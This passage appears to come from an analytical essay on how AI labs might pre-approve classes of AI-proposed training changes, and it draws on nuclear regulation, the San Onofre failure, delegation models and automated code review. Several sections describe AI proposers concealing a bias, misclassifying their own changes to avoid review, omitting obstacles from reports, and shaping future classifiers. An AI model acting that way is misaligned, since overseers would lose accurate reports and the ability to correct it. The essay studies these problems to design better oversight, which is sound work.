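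The classifier needs more judgment when the boundary is worded vaguely. A limit of 35% requires none, but the nuclear rule's wording, "more than a minimal increase" in risk, requires a good deal, so the engineer who applies it takes over part of the regulator's work. A laboratory that gives an AI classifier vague conditions may therefore delegate more judgment than it intended.

Wednesday's reviewer had to predict what more dialogues would do to the model, while someone who samples changes two weeks later can look at the model itself. People who read reports can also notice a trend across many changes that nobody would see in one. But these checks come after the change, so they can only limit further harm or lead someone to undo the change.

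### When a boundary is worth drawing

Lawyers have long debated a similar choice between rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, and standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually take more work to create but less to interpret and apply.

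A standing pre-authorization with measurable conditions is a rule. Case-by-case approval resembles a standard because reviewers work out what is acceptable one change at a time, although they do so before the change is made, while standards are usually applied afterward.

Whether advance approval saves time therefore depends heavily on the number of similar changes. Suppose that the researchers spent 60 hours on the January boundary. Each change inside it saves 36 minutes of review, except for the one in ten that reviewers later sample and spend just as long on. The average saving is about 32 minutes, so it takes about 111 changes to save 60 hours. At 150 changes a week, that takes less than a week. A team with three proposals a week would need 37 weeks, and by then a new model might have made the boundary out of date. A laboratory starts pretraining runs perhaps once or twice a year, so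 the time saved on them would never make up for the work of setting a boundary.

This calculation includes only reviewers' time. A rule also causes mistakes, because it covers some changes it should exclude and excludes some it should cover. Kaplow separates this problem from the choice of timing. A rule can be complex, like a permitted region defined by five training settings together, and a standard can be as simple as "avoid significant risk". A laboratory can therefore reduce a rule's mistakes by adding detail, but this takes more work in January.

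Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out how it applies to what they plan to do. An AI agent can easily check a written boundary thousands of times, so it could plan its experiments to stay within it. This is useful if the boundary is in the right place, but the same checking also makes any gap easy to find.

### General permits

Environmental agencies have used both arrangements for decades. In *The Permit Power Revisited*, Biber and Ruhl (2014) compare them as specific and general permits. For a specific permit, an agency gathers facts about one applicant's plan, deliberates, and writes a permit for that applicant alone. For a general permit, as Biber and Ruhl define it, the agency describes a broad category of activity without considering a particular applicant.

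A review on the legal site Jotwell singles out the example of the US Army Corps of Engineers, which issues both general permits and individual ones for dredging and filling in rivers and wetlands. The Clean Water Act allows the Corps to issue a general permit only for activities that are similar in nature and have minimal effects, separately and together. The permit lasts at most five years, so the Corps has to decide again even if nobody complains.

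Those conditions suit some AI changes better than others. Adjustments to the proportions of familiar data are similar enough for one group to consider together. New graders are not, because each rewards something different, and what reviewers learned about one may not apply to the next. A fixed expiry date would also suit AI development, because a boundary based on January's models may be wrong for the following year's models.

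Biber and Ruhl argue that general permits can work well even for complex problems if certain conditions hold, and their article became the basis for recommendations to federal agencies on designing permit programs. But an agency that issues a general permit learns less. Legal Planet's *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State* (2014), a summary of the same work, notes that general permits ask applicants for very little information. The Jotwell review lists revealing information and fitting regulation to particular circumstances among the benefits of permits. A laboratory also loses information when it approves a class of changes in advance. Reviewers who read proposals every day learn what the agents are trying to do, and they need that knowledge to draw the next boundary well. The audit sample preserves some of it.

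A written limit makes decisions more consistent than case-by-case review, where two tired reviewers may disagree about the same data mix. But a reviewer who misjudges a data mix lets one bad change through, while a group that sets the limit in the wrong place lets through every bad change of that kind until someone notices.

### Authority without information

A person who can refuse any change may not control what happens. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who understands a proposal has both. One who doesn't will usually accept what a subordinate recommends, because any other choice might be worse, and the subordinate then has the real authority.

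In their model, the superior's favorite project is worth *B* to her. She learns enough to choose it with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns enough to recommend a project with probability *e*. The subordinate recommends its own favorite, which on average is worth a fraction *α* of *B* to the superior. Before the cost of her effort, her expected benefit is:

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

Suppose that reviewers understand one change in ten, that the AI proposer always has a recommendation, and that its recommendations are worth 80% of the best choice, whose value is *B*. Individual approval then yields 0.1*B* + 0.9 × 0.8*B*, or 0.82*B*. With no review, the result would be 0.80*B*. The right to refuse any change therefore adds only 0.02*B*, before the laboratory subtracts the cost of the reviewers' time. If reviewers had time to understand half of the changes, the result would be 0.90*B*.

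Aghion and Tirole identify overload and urgency as two ways a superior loses real authority. A superior who starts investigating only after a subordinate reports may have to accept the report for lack of time. Their example is outside examiners who first think about a thesis when it arrives. A boundary drawn in January avoids this problem because the researchers can investigate before their answer is holding up an expensive run.

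Two features of the model apply poorly to AI systems. One of its main reasons for handing over formal authority is that subordinates try harder to find good projects when nobody can overrule them, but an agent that already produces 200 proposals a week presumably doesn't need that incentive. The model also assumes that the subordinate's favorite project has some value for the superior, which makes it reasonable for her to approve projects she doesn't understand. If an AI system might propose something harmful, a reviewer who doesn't understand the proposal should refuse it. The model therefore explains why overloaded reviewers approve proposals, but it doesn't give a laboratory reason to be comfortable with those approvals.

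### How wide should the envelope be?

Bengt Holmström introduced a simple economic model of this question in 1977. In it, an approver offers a set of permitted actions, and a better-informed proposer with somewhat different aims chooses one. For example, division managers at many companies decide on investments up to a certain size and refer larger ones to their superiors (Alonso and Matouschek, *Relational Delegation*, 2004).

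In the simplest case, the right action is a number *θ* between 0 and 1, such as the best share of dialogues in a data mix. Every value is equally likely, and only the proposer knows *θ*. The proposer wants *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias, and the approver knows *b*. If the proposer takes action *a*, the approver's loss is the squared error, (*a* − *θ*)². The approver permits any action up to a cap *c*.

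1. The proposer chooses *θ* + *b* if the cap allows it, and otherwise chooses *c*.
2. If *θ* is below *c* − *b*, the cap has no effect and the loss is *b*². This happens with probability *c* − *b*, so it contributes *b*²(*c* − *b*) to the expected loss.
3. If *θ* is above *c* − *b*, the proposer chooses *c* and the loss is (*c* − *θ*)². Integrating this from *c* − *b* to 1 gives *b*³/3 + (1 − *c*)³/3.
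4. The expected loss is therefore *b*²(*c* − *b*) + *b*³/3 + (1 − *c*)³/3.
5. As the cap rises, the expected loss changes at the rate *b*² − (1 − *c*)². This is zero when 1 − *c* = *b*, so the best cap is 1 − *b*.
6. Putting *c* = 1 − *b* into step 4 gives an expected loss of *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

The result holds for *b* up to one half. These steps find the best cap, but some other set of permitted actions might do better. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, give conditions under which an unbroken range is best and find that these conditions hold when the two parties' preferences are close enough. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, confirm this for the uniform case and give a way to check the cap. It should be the action the approver would choose knowing only that *θ* is high enough for the cap to matter. With *b* = 0.1, the cap matters when *θ* is above 0.8, and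 the average *θ* above 0.8 is 0.9, which equals the cap.

An approver who decides without any information does best to choose 0.5 every time, for an expected loss of 1/12, or 0.0833. Delegation compares with that as follows:

| Bias *b* | Best cap | Loss with the best cap | Loss with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0023 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0293 | 0.0400 |
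| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0540 | 0.0900 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 |

At a bias of 0.1, most of the improvement comes from using the proposer's knowledge, which reduces the loss from 0.0833 to 0.0100 even without a cap. The best cap removes 13% of the remaining loss. At a bias of 0.5, delegation has no benefit because the best cap is so low that the proposer always chooses it.

Suppose that a reviewer can always find the right action, but that review takes time. Suppose also that the largest possible error, choosing 1 when the right action is 0, would be as bad for the laboratory as spending 100 hours on review. With *b* = 0.1, individual review is then better than the cap only if it takes less than 52 minutes per change, which is equivalent to 0.0087 of the loss from the largest error. A reviewer who substitutes their own estimate for the proposer's choice, and whose estimates are typically off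 by more than about 0.093, does worse than the cap even if the review takes no time.

Of the remaining loss of 0.0087, 0.0080 comes from actions below the cap, where the proposer takes 0.1 more than it should and nobody stops it. This is a reason to examine a sample of the permitted changes, because a laboratory that reviewed only requests to exceed the cap would miss most of the bias.

### A bias that nobody knows

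Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, object that classic models of delegation assume the approver knows the proposer's bias, which is unrealistic for AI systems. A wrong guess about the bias can greatly increase the loss. If the laboratory sets the cap at 0.9 because it believes the bias is 0.1, but it is really 0.3, the expected loss is 0.063, more than seven times what the laboratory expects. The laboratory would turn down a review that imposed a loss of 0.02 per change, although the review would be well worth having. If the bias is above about 0.35, the laboratory would do better to ignore the proposer and choose 0.5 every time.

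A proposer might also conceal its bias by asking for only a little too much while the laboratory is measuring it. Random sampling makes this harder because the proposer doesn't know which changes people will examine, so it has to behave well on all of them. But sampling works only if the examiner can tell what the right action was. In Alonso and Matouschek's 2004 model, everyone learns the right action after each decision. A laboratory that trains a model with 30% dialogues sees how that model behaves, but it may never find out whether 25% would have been better.

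The cap still limits the damage from a concealed bias. A proposer that always wanted as much as possible would choose the cap every time, and the expected loss would be 0.243 with a cap of 0.9 and 0.123 with a cap of 0.7. But if the bias really is 0.1, the lower cap raises the expected loss from 0.0087 to 0.0153. Neither cap helps against a proposer that wants too little of something, such as safety data, so the approver has to know the direction of the bias or set a floor as well.

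*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an approver who does not know which values of *θ* are likely and wants to minimize the worst possible loss. With a fixed envelope, the approver can do no better than to let the proposer choose freely if the bias is at most one half, and should fix the action at 0.5 if it is larger. Any envelope that lets the action depend on the proposer's information exposes the approver to the full bias for at least one value of *θ*.

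He and colleagues find that an approver can do better by varying the envelope at random. The best rule always offers a low default action, forbids a range of actions just above it, and sometimes permits a range higher up. The gap stops the proposer from moving slightly above the default whenever it likes. With a bias of 0.5, this reduces the worst-case loss from 0.25 to about 0.17, but with a bias of 0.1, the improvement is about one part in 8,000. The same rule gives the best guarantee when the approver knows only an upper limit on the bias, even if the bias varies from case to case. A laboratory could likewise design for the largest bias it considers plausible, but it would still need evidence for that limit, which is hard to get when a proposer conceals its aims.

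### Other assumptions that may fail

The shape of the best envelope also depends on which actions are likely to be right. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example with a bias of 0.1 in which the right action is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability. If the approver permits only those two actions, the proposer chooses the right one each time and the loss is zero. The best cap has a loss of 0.005, because it lets the proposer take 0.5 when 0.4 is right. A short list of approved data mixes could therefore work better than a limit on the share of dialogues, if the laboratory knows which mixes it is likely to need.

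Most training changes also involve more than one number. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) shows that with two actions, separate caps may no longer be the best envelope. If the proposer wants far too much of both, separate caps have to be so low that they leave it no choice. A budget for the total limits the excess and still lets the proposer use what it knows about how to divide that total.

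Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that the proposer already knows the right action. An AI system often has to train a model to find out. If a proposer with a bias of 0.1 knows nothing about *θ*, it will choose 0.6, the average right action plus its bias. The expected loss is then 0.0933, which is worse than if the approver had made an uninformed decision. In Ball and Gao's model, the proposer can learn *θ* only through effort it would rather avoid, and the approver may gain by forbidding the action that an ignorant proposer would choose. A laboratory could get a similar effect more directly by requiring small-scale test results with each proposal.

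Herrmann and colleagues treat the proposer's beliefs, its values and its reach (the range of things it can do) as separate unknowns. They prove that people will be willing to delegate every possible decision to an AI system only if its values match theirs almost perfectly. Delegating one kind of decision can be sensible despite a moderate mismatch if the system is accurate enough. This supports approving narrow classes of decisions in advance, but a system with greater reach also meets different problems. An agent with permission to adjust data mixes may find new sources of data or new ways to combine them, so its decisions may differ from those people had in mind when they gave permission. The proof assumes that both sides act as perfectly consistent decision-makers, which neither people nor current AI models are.

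### Who loses a voice

Case-by-case approval can give outsiders a pending decision to object to. When a nuclear plant needs a license amendment, the Atomic Energy Act lets people whose interests the amendment may affect request a hearing. If the amendment involves a significant hazard, the NRC must also give notice of its proposed action before acting, according to eCFR's *Issuance of amendment*. An amendment involves a significant hazard if it would significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident, make a new kind of accident possible, or significantly reduce a margin of safety. If the NRC finds that it would do none of these, it can issue the amendment before holding a hearing.

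A company can make a change under 50.59 without advance notice or a hearing. A neighbor of the plant may first learn of the change from the company's next report to the NRC, or may never learn of it if the company screened it out. By classifying the change, the company therefore also decides whether the public gets a chance to speak.

A public hearing takes time and expert help, and few people would want one for every replacement valve. But outsiders sometimes know things that neither the company nor the regulator does, and people who bear the risk have a claim to be heard even when they have no new information.

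One remedy is to let the public comment on what the class covers before it is approved. The Clean Water Act requires notice and an opportunity for a public hearing before the Army Corps of Engineers issues a general permit, but not for each project that later uses it. The public can therefore comment before anyone has spent money on a particular project. However, people are less likely to take an interest in a category than in a project next door, so the comments may come mostly from companies that expect to use the permit.

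The public has no right to a hearing on an AI laboratory's fine-tune under either arrangement, so the people who would lose the chance to object are mostly inside the company. A security engineer or safety team member who sees proposals in a shared queue can object to one before it goes ahead, even if someone else decides. If most changes no longer enter the queue, they have to rely on the monthly report. A laboratory could include them in the group that draws the boundary of the class and let any of them suspend the class until the approver has considered an objection. Customers and the public could comment on a published version of the boundary before each renewal, though a laboratory might have to withhold details that would help someone evade it.

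## Whether the AI that proposes a change can classify it

A well-drawn boundary offers no protection against changes that the classifier puts on the wrong side of it. The AI agent that proposes a change is the easiest choice of classifier because it already has the plan and can apply the boundary tests in seconds, but it may also have an incentive to favor a particular classification.

Suppose an agent wants to edit a script that prepares training data, and the laboratory's grader uses the same script. The edit belongs outside the envelope because it alters the grader. The agent may classify it as inside because it misreads the code, or out of self-interest, because a review would delay its experiment by a day. It may also not know that the grader uses the script, in which case it will misclassify the edit even if it is careful and honest. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes,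 but greater capability does not make it honest or give it information it lacks.

### The steam generators at San Onofre

Reactor operators have decades of experience classifying their own proposed changes under 50.59. The best-known failure happened at San Onofre, a plant that Southern California Edison operated.

In a steam generator, hot radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils clean water outside them. Edison replaced the generators in Unit 2 in January 2010 and those in Unit 3 a year later. KPBS's *Inspector Faults Regulator On San Onofre Nuclear Plant Review* puts the cost of the overhaul at $670 million. The new tubes used an alloy that resists corrosion better but transfers about 10% less heat, Utility Dive reports, so the new generators were larger and had more tubes.

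Edison planned from the start to use 50.59. According to the environmental group Friends of the Earth, its specification required the manufacturer, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, to supply an engineering evaluation justifying the replacement without prior approval. The group said this in comments that the NRC answers in its *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*. Edison obtained license amendments for the technical specifications that the new generators affected, such as the criteria for inspecting and repairing tubes, but classified the rest of the replacement as a change that needed no approval.

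NRC inspectors examined that classification in 2009 and raised no objection. *NRC OIG's San Onofre Inspection Quotes* (2014), a blog's copy of interviews from a later inquiry, suggests why. The inspector who reviewed the generators was doing about his second 50.59 inspection. The guidance allowed 350 hours for inspecting a generator replacement, but only about 60 of those were for the design, including the 50.59 review.

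On January 31, 2012, a tube in Unit 3 leaked. Edison estimated the radiation dose to a member of the public at about one two-millionth of the annual limit. But more than 100 tubes had worn by rubbing against one another, which the NRC (2013) had never seen in generators of this type. Neither reactor ran again, and Edison announced their permanent closure in June 2013. The utilities' share of the cost was more than $1.4 billion.

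Mitsubishi had underestimated how fast steam and water would flow past the tubes, partly because its engineers used the wrong definition of the gap between the tubes. The tubes vibrated in a direction that designers across the industry had assumed they could ignore, and the supports held them too loosely to stop the vibration.

### Was the classification wrong?

In an October 2014 report, the NRC's Inspector General, its internal investigator, called the 2009 inspection a "missed opportunity" and found "no assurance the NRC reached the correct conclusion" about the need for a license amendment (Lee, 2014, *San Onofre Report Faults Oversight by Regulators*).

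*Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) describes two errors that Edison made. Edison switched computer programs for stress analysis and classified the switch as a revision to part of a method, when it was a change to a different method. The NRC had approved the new program for that use, so the mistake was a minor violation. The Inspector General also found that Edison's screening did not mention at least 14 other methods of evaluation that had changed.

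In October 2015, the NRC nevertheless decided that Edison had been right to conclude that it needed no license amendment for the replacement. If the NRC's decision was correct, Edison had correctly classified a change that led to the plant's closure. Dapas and colleagues explain that the 50.59 evaluation never included the design error because nobody had recognized it. An official who investigated the leak said the rule would have required Edison to act differently if it had known the true flow speeds.

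The plant's safety analysis report, which served as the baseline, also had gaps. It contained little detail about the generators because manufacturers generally treat their design criteria as trade secrets. World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem* reports that the safety analysis report also omitted many changes made to the generators over 25 years, and that NRC staff documented reviews of only two of the six updates Edison submitted in a decade.

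The role of self-interest is harder to establish. Mitsubishi's designers knew that the new generators would contain a higher proportion of steam than earlier ones, and they considered several ways to reduce it but rejected them all. According to Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Root Cause Analysis Report for tube wear*, one difficulty was that such changes might make the design harder to justify under 50.59. The Los Angeles Times' *Officials rejected some changes to crippled San Onofre generators* (2013) reports that Edward Markey, then a congressman, accused the companies of having "cut safety corners to avoid a new NRC licensing process". Mitsubishi replied that none of the alternatives would have had enough effect. Atomic Insights' *San Onofre steam generators*, a commentary sympathetic to nuclear power, attributes the failure to an honest mistake by skilled engineers.

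An NRC investigation did not substantiate an allegation that an Edison employee had deliberately given inspectors incomplete information. But KPBS reports that Edison acknowledges it did not mention the design problem at a 2006 meeting with the NRC.

The NRC sees no harm in a company designing a change to fit within 50.59. This is generally reasonable, because a limit is supposed to influence what people propose. But at San Onofre, the wish to stay within the limit counted against modifications that would have reduced the steam. A limit can therefore discourage safer designs as well as more dangerous ones.

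### Would a full review have found the flaw?

Elmo Collins, who had run the NRC regional office responsible for San Onofre, told the Inspector General that the generators were "basically unlicensable". Collins thought that reviewers would have questioned, in particular, why the design allowed steam to make up 95% of the volume in part of the generator when no other plant exceeded 90%. The former director of the NRC's reactor office disagreed that the rule was at fault. The director said that the 50.59 process is not meant to stop a company from buying bad equipment, and that about 53 plants had replaced their generators under it without similar trouble.

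Mitsubishi argues that nobody could have foreseen this kind of vibration, and that even a more accurate flow calculation would have shown an adequate margin against the kind its designers did consider. This is a good defense of the engineers but a weaker answer to Collins, because a reviewer can stop an unusual design without predicting how it will fail. It is uncertain whether the questions would have led to a sound design. Collins spoke with hindsight and acknowledged that a license review does not validate a design.

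The case suggests a risk for a laboratory whose classifier reads only the proposer's description of a change. If the proposer has misjudged the change, the classifier will probably repeat the mistake.

### AI on the nuclear questions

In *Automating 50.59s with AI*, a 2025 presentation to the NRC, Fox considers whether AI can do the classification that Edison's engineers did. Fox heads Nuclearn, which sells AI software to nuclear plants. For every full evaluation under 50.59, Fox counts about ten screenings and 100 decisions on whether the rule applies.

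Fox first gives an example without specialized software. Claude Opus 4.1, a leading model at the time, was asked to screen a plant's postponement of a turbine valve test and produced four screening questions. Fox judges them wrong because the industry handbook has only two, and says the model confused screening with the earlier decision on whether the rule applies.

That verdict may be too harsh. The model's questions covered adverse effects on a design function, changes to procedures, changes to evaluation methods, and tests that the safety analysis report does not describe. These closely match the rule's definitions, which Dapas and colleagues describe as the screening criteria. The model may have divided two broad questions into four narrower ones. If people who know the rule can disagree about whether a classifier used the right questions, a laboratory will need a set of agreed answers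 before it can measure a classifier's accuracy.

Nuclearn's own system splits the work among several agents. One looks up the technical specifications, another searches the safety analysis report, and another checks the draft for oversights. Deciding whether the rule applies takes more than 20 steps and 80 calls to a model, partly because the answer can depend on other regulations. Fox considers AI ready for use in this decision and in the screening. Full evaluation is possible but difficult, because it needs knowledge that experienced staff have never written down and sometimes requires new engineering calculations. Fox therefore recommends AI as a research aid for evaluations and answers "maybe" on whether its reports are rigorous enough.

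Fox gives no error rates, and the best models have improved considerably since Opus 4.1. But Fox's proposed division of labor carries a risk because AI would make the screening decisions, which the company does not report to the NRC.

### Code changes that merge without a reviewer

Software companies already let AI classify changes on a large scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves some code changes without human review. Meta built it because reviewers were falling behind as each developer submitted 51% more changes than a year earlier, mostly due to AI agents.

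For changes that AI tools write, RADAR begins with fixed rules that exclude certain code, such as code subject to financial reporting law. It then applies a risk score from a separate model, which Meta (2025) trained to predict whether a change will cause a failure in a live product. Changes from most AI sources must be among the safest 20% by this score, while changes from sources with a good record must be among the safest 50%. Finally, an AI reviewer reads the code and must place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A change that fails any of these checks goes to a person.

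RADAR also excludes some automated tools by name. A person has to review changes from any tool whose name contains a word such as "test", because Meta does not want software altering its test systems unsupervised. This resembles the nuclear rule's control of evaluation methods, but it relies on names, which are easy to get wrong.

By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed caused failures in live products at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often.

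Adams and colleagues do not claim that RADAR caused the difference, and selection could explain much of it. At one setting, the risk score flags 10% of changes, catching 60% of those that cause failures and missing the other 40%. The flagged changes then have six times the average failure rate, and the rest have 0.44 times the average. A company could therefore see a nearly fourteenfold difference between the two groups even if the review accomplished nothing.

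Vercel, a web hosting company, describes a similar classifier in *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. It labels 92% of changes affecting security as high risk, but only 0.2% of changes to visual styling. Vercel tuned it to err toward false alarms and requires it to quote lines of the code before rating a change. However, the classifier rates a change as low risk if it finds no evidence of danger. This default is dangerous for a new grader, though it is sensible for a color scheme.

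PyTorch (2026), the project behind a widely used open-source toolkit for building AI models, planned in May to make an open version of RADAR. Its maintainers were also willing to consider accepting code that nobody had reviewed if people had reviewed a program that verifies it. People would then apply their judgment to the classifier instead of to each change.

These results apply only partly to training changes. When bad code breaks a product, engineers usually trace the failure to a particular change, which gives Meta examples for training a risk score. A fine-tune that makes a model slightly more deceptive may never cause a failure that anyone traces back to it, so a laboratory has far fewer examples.

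### Whether a proposer will report against itself

Meta's risk score does not depend on the author's opinion of a change. A laboratory that lets an AI agent classify the changes it proposes relies on that agent to report facts that would delay those changes.

The evidence on this is mixed. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. An agent that leaves out a missing file might also leave out that it could not find the list of protected graders, and nothing in its report would alert a classifier to the omission. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced the omissions, so telling an agent what to report can help with at least some of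 the problem.

If a laboratory rewards agents for completed experiments, and review slows experiments down, training may make agents more likely to classify changes as pre-authorized.

A laboratory can give an agent tasks in which it will come across a fact that should send its change to review, and count how often the agent reports that fact. The result applies only to the model tested, because another model may behave differently.

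### A new model is also a new classifier

The laboratory has to test its classifier again after every update, because a new model may apply the same written envelope differently.

Stark describes how the software company Ona uses an AI agent to approve low-risk code changes. Replacing the AI model counts as a material change to the approval policy, and changing the agent's instructions or criteria requires a senior executive's explicit consent.

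A laboratory can follow the same rule by treating any update to the classifier as a change of evaluation method, which a person always reviews. To give the reviewer evidence, the laboratory can run the new classifier on 100 past changes that belonged outside the envelope. Collecting them takes ten weeks at ten a week. A fall from 90 recognized cases to 80 would be a clear warning. But a new model may have been trained on text about the old cases, so the laboratory should keep them out of the training data and add new cases to the test.

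Keeping the old classifier avoids this work, but it means a weaker model has to judge a stronger model's proposals. If the proposer is training the next model, that model may become the next classifier. The proposer could then influence how the laboratory classifies later proposals without misclassifying any of its own.

### Fifty-two misfiled changes a year

In the example of 200 changes a week, ten belong outside the envelope. A classifier that called all 200 "inside" would be right 95% of the time, so overall accuracy is misleading. The laboratory needs to know what share of the ten the classifier recognizes.

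Suppose the AI recognizes 90% of the changes that need review. One change a week, or 52 a year, then goes ahead without it. If people examine a random 10% of the changes that went ahead without approval, the chance that the sample includes none of the 52 is 0.9⁵², or 0.4%. The laboratory will therefore almost certainly discover during the year that its classifier makes mistakes.

Discovering the individual mistakes is much harder. On average the audit finds about five of the 52, each only after the change is in use, and the other 47 remain. The first warning may also take some time. Even if the classifier misfiles a change every week, or about four a month, the audit misses all of a month's mistakes 63% of the time, so the laboratory should usually expect a clean monthly report.

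| Outside changes recognized | Misfiled per year | Found by a 10% audit, on average | Chance that the audit finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 104 | 10 | Below 0.01% |
| 90% | 52 | 5 | 0.4% |
| 95% | 26 | 2 to 3 | 6% |
| 99% | 5 | 0 or 1 | 59% |

As the classifier improves, its mistakes become harder to find by audit. If it made only five a year, people would have to examine about 45% of the unreviewed changes to have a 95% chance of finding even one. It is therefore hard to confirm by audit that a classifier is excellent, although an audit can show that one is poor. A laboratory can get better evidence by planting test proposals that it knows fall outside the pre-authorization, as long as the classifier cannot tell them from real ones.

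The table's figures also depend on auditors recognizing every misfiled change they examine. If they recognize 80% of them, the chance of finding none of the 52 rises only from 0.4% to 1.3%. But if the mistakes come from a gap in the laboratory's records, the auditors may lack the same information and find none of them, however many changes they examine.

### Four remedies

The most dependable remedy is to replace judgment with mechanical tests where possible. A program can compare files and send any change that touches the graders, tests, logs or access permissions to a person. It can also read how much compute a change would use from the job request, and a persuasive description doesn't affect the result. In the example of the shared script, checking the edit against a list of every file the grader uses would have caught it, whether the agent was mistaken, dishonest or uninformed.

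The list of files the grader uses has to be complete. If an engineer connects the grader to a second script and forgets to list it, the comparison will miss changes to that script, so it is better to have software record which files the grader loads. Even with a complete list, comparing files can't determine whether a new batch of documents will teach a model something harmful.

A **separate classifier** can handle questions that need judgment. Suppose the proposer and a second model each recognize 90% of outside changes, and a flag from either sends a change to a person. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of outside changes get through, or about five a year. If the second model misses half of the 52 a year that the proposer misses, 26 get through. Two copies of one model reading the same summary could miss nearly the same changes, letting through close to 52.

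The 2009 inspection at San Onofre was a second classification, but it relied on Edison's documents. After the leak, an NRC researcher ran a separate model of the generators and found inconsistencies with the company's model. A second classifier should therefore examine the code, data and settings directly, and preferably come from a different model family. This requires more resources than reading a summary, but far fewer than a human review.

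**Treating doubt as outside** means that a change goes to a person unless the classifier has good evidence that it belongs in the class. How much doubt is acceptable depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a change belongs outside, *r* the cost of reviewing it, and *L* the average loss if nobody does. Review is worthwhile when:

*pL* > *r*

If a review takes 36 minutes and a missed change loses the laboratory the equivalent of 100 hours, the threshold for review is 0.6%. Since 5% of all proposals belong outside the pre-authorization, a classifier with no information about a change should send it to a person. To skip review, it needs evidence that lowers the probability from 5% to about 0.6%. Vercel's default would fail this test because it gives a change a low rating when evidence is lacking. Sending doubtful changes to a person works against honest error, as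 long as the classifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right. It is weak against self-interest, because a dishonest agent can report that it has no doubts, and against gaps in the classifier's information that it does not detect.

Penalties can offset what a proposer gains by misfiling a change. If an audit examines one change in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain to deter a proposer that weighs the two. For example, an agent that could avoid a one-day wait by misfiling would need to face a suspension of more than ten days.

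It is unclear whether an AI system would respond to a suspension in this way. The laboratory could instead train the system not to misfile changes, but the system might learn to avoid only the misfilings that the grader detects. Suspension still limits further damage, whatever the system's goals. Meta similarly blocks an automated tool with a history of reversed changes, even if another tool with a clean record may keep making identical edits.

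Penalties can also discourage self-reporting, because an agent that loses its permissions whenever anyone learns of a misfiled change has a reason not to mention one it notices later. The laboratory should therefore suspend an agent for misfilings that auditors find, but not for those the agent promptly reports itself. It can also require every proposal to list what the agent could not check, and send proposals with any unchecked items to a person.

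## How small approved changes add up

Even a perfect classifier assesses changes one at a time, so it can pass a long series of small changes that add up to a large departure from the original baseline, one that nobody would have approved. An audit sample may not reveal this cumulative drift, because every change in the sample was correctly classified.

Drift has three causes. The first is repeated small losses, where each change uses up a little margin and nobody limits the total. The second is a moving baseline, which hides these losses because each approved change becomes part of the standard for judging the next, and nobody compares the current state with the original. The third is interaction, where changes that are harmless separately do damage together. A control that works against one cause may miss another. For example, a limit on total losses doesn't prevent damage from an interaction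 that nobody measures.

### Half the margin in seven steps

Under the nuclear guideline on radiation doses, a change may use up to 10% of the margin between the current calculated dose and the legal limit without approval. A plant with a calculated dose of 25 rem, a limit of 300 rem and no tighter guideline for that accident has a margin of 275 rem, so one change may add up to 27.5 rem. If it adds the full amount, the next change starts from 52.5 rem, with a margin of 247.5 rem, and may add up to 24.75 rem.

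Each maximal change leaves 90% of the margin it found. After *n* of them, the remaining margin in rem is:

275 × 0.9ⁿ

| Maximal changes | Calculated dose (rem) | Share of original margin used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5 | 10% |
| 3 | 99.5 | 27% |
| 7 | 168.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 204.1 | 65% |
| 22 | 272.9 | 90% |

The dose never reaches 300 rem, however many changes the company makes, so a check against the legal limit would always pass.

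A fixed total budget gives a different result. Suppose the company could add a total of 27.5 rem to the original 25 without approval. It could do so in one change or in 11 changes of 2.5 rem each, but any increase beyond 52.5 rem would need approval.

Graham Wallis, one of the experts who advise the NRC on reactor safety, objected to the 10% guideline before the rule was final. In comments attached to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Final Rule* (1999), Wallis wrote that a succession of such cuts "eventually effectively reduces that margin to zero". Wallis argued that margins exist because predictions are uncertain, so using them up makes sense only if the uncertainty has shrunk, which nobody had shown. Wallis also warned that companies would adapt to the new rule.

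The committee as a whole wanted the NRC to justify the choice of 10% and explain how it would manage frequent use. Some members were satisfied because the reviewers' guidelines cap the total. They were right about accidents with a tight guideline. For a broken steam generator tube, for example, the guideline is 30 rem, so a plant at 25 rem can add only 5 more, however many changes it makes. The example above has no such protection because the only ceiling is the legal limit.

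Losses grow faster when each change is allowed a share of the present risk instead of a share of the remaining margin. In its draft handbook, the Nuclear Energy Institute proposed that a change could raise the calculated frequency of an accident by up to 10% of its current value. Seven such increases nearly double the frequency, and 22 multiply it by about eight. The draft also let a change double the calculated likelihood that a component malfunctions, so five changes could make a malfunction 32 times as likely. Both limits apply to each change separately, but other requirements would often stop such a series. For instance, the equipment must still meet engineering codes, and an accident may not move into a more frequent category without approval.

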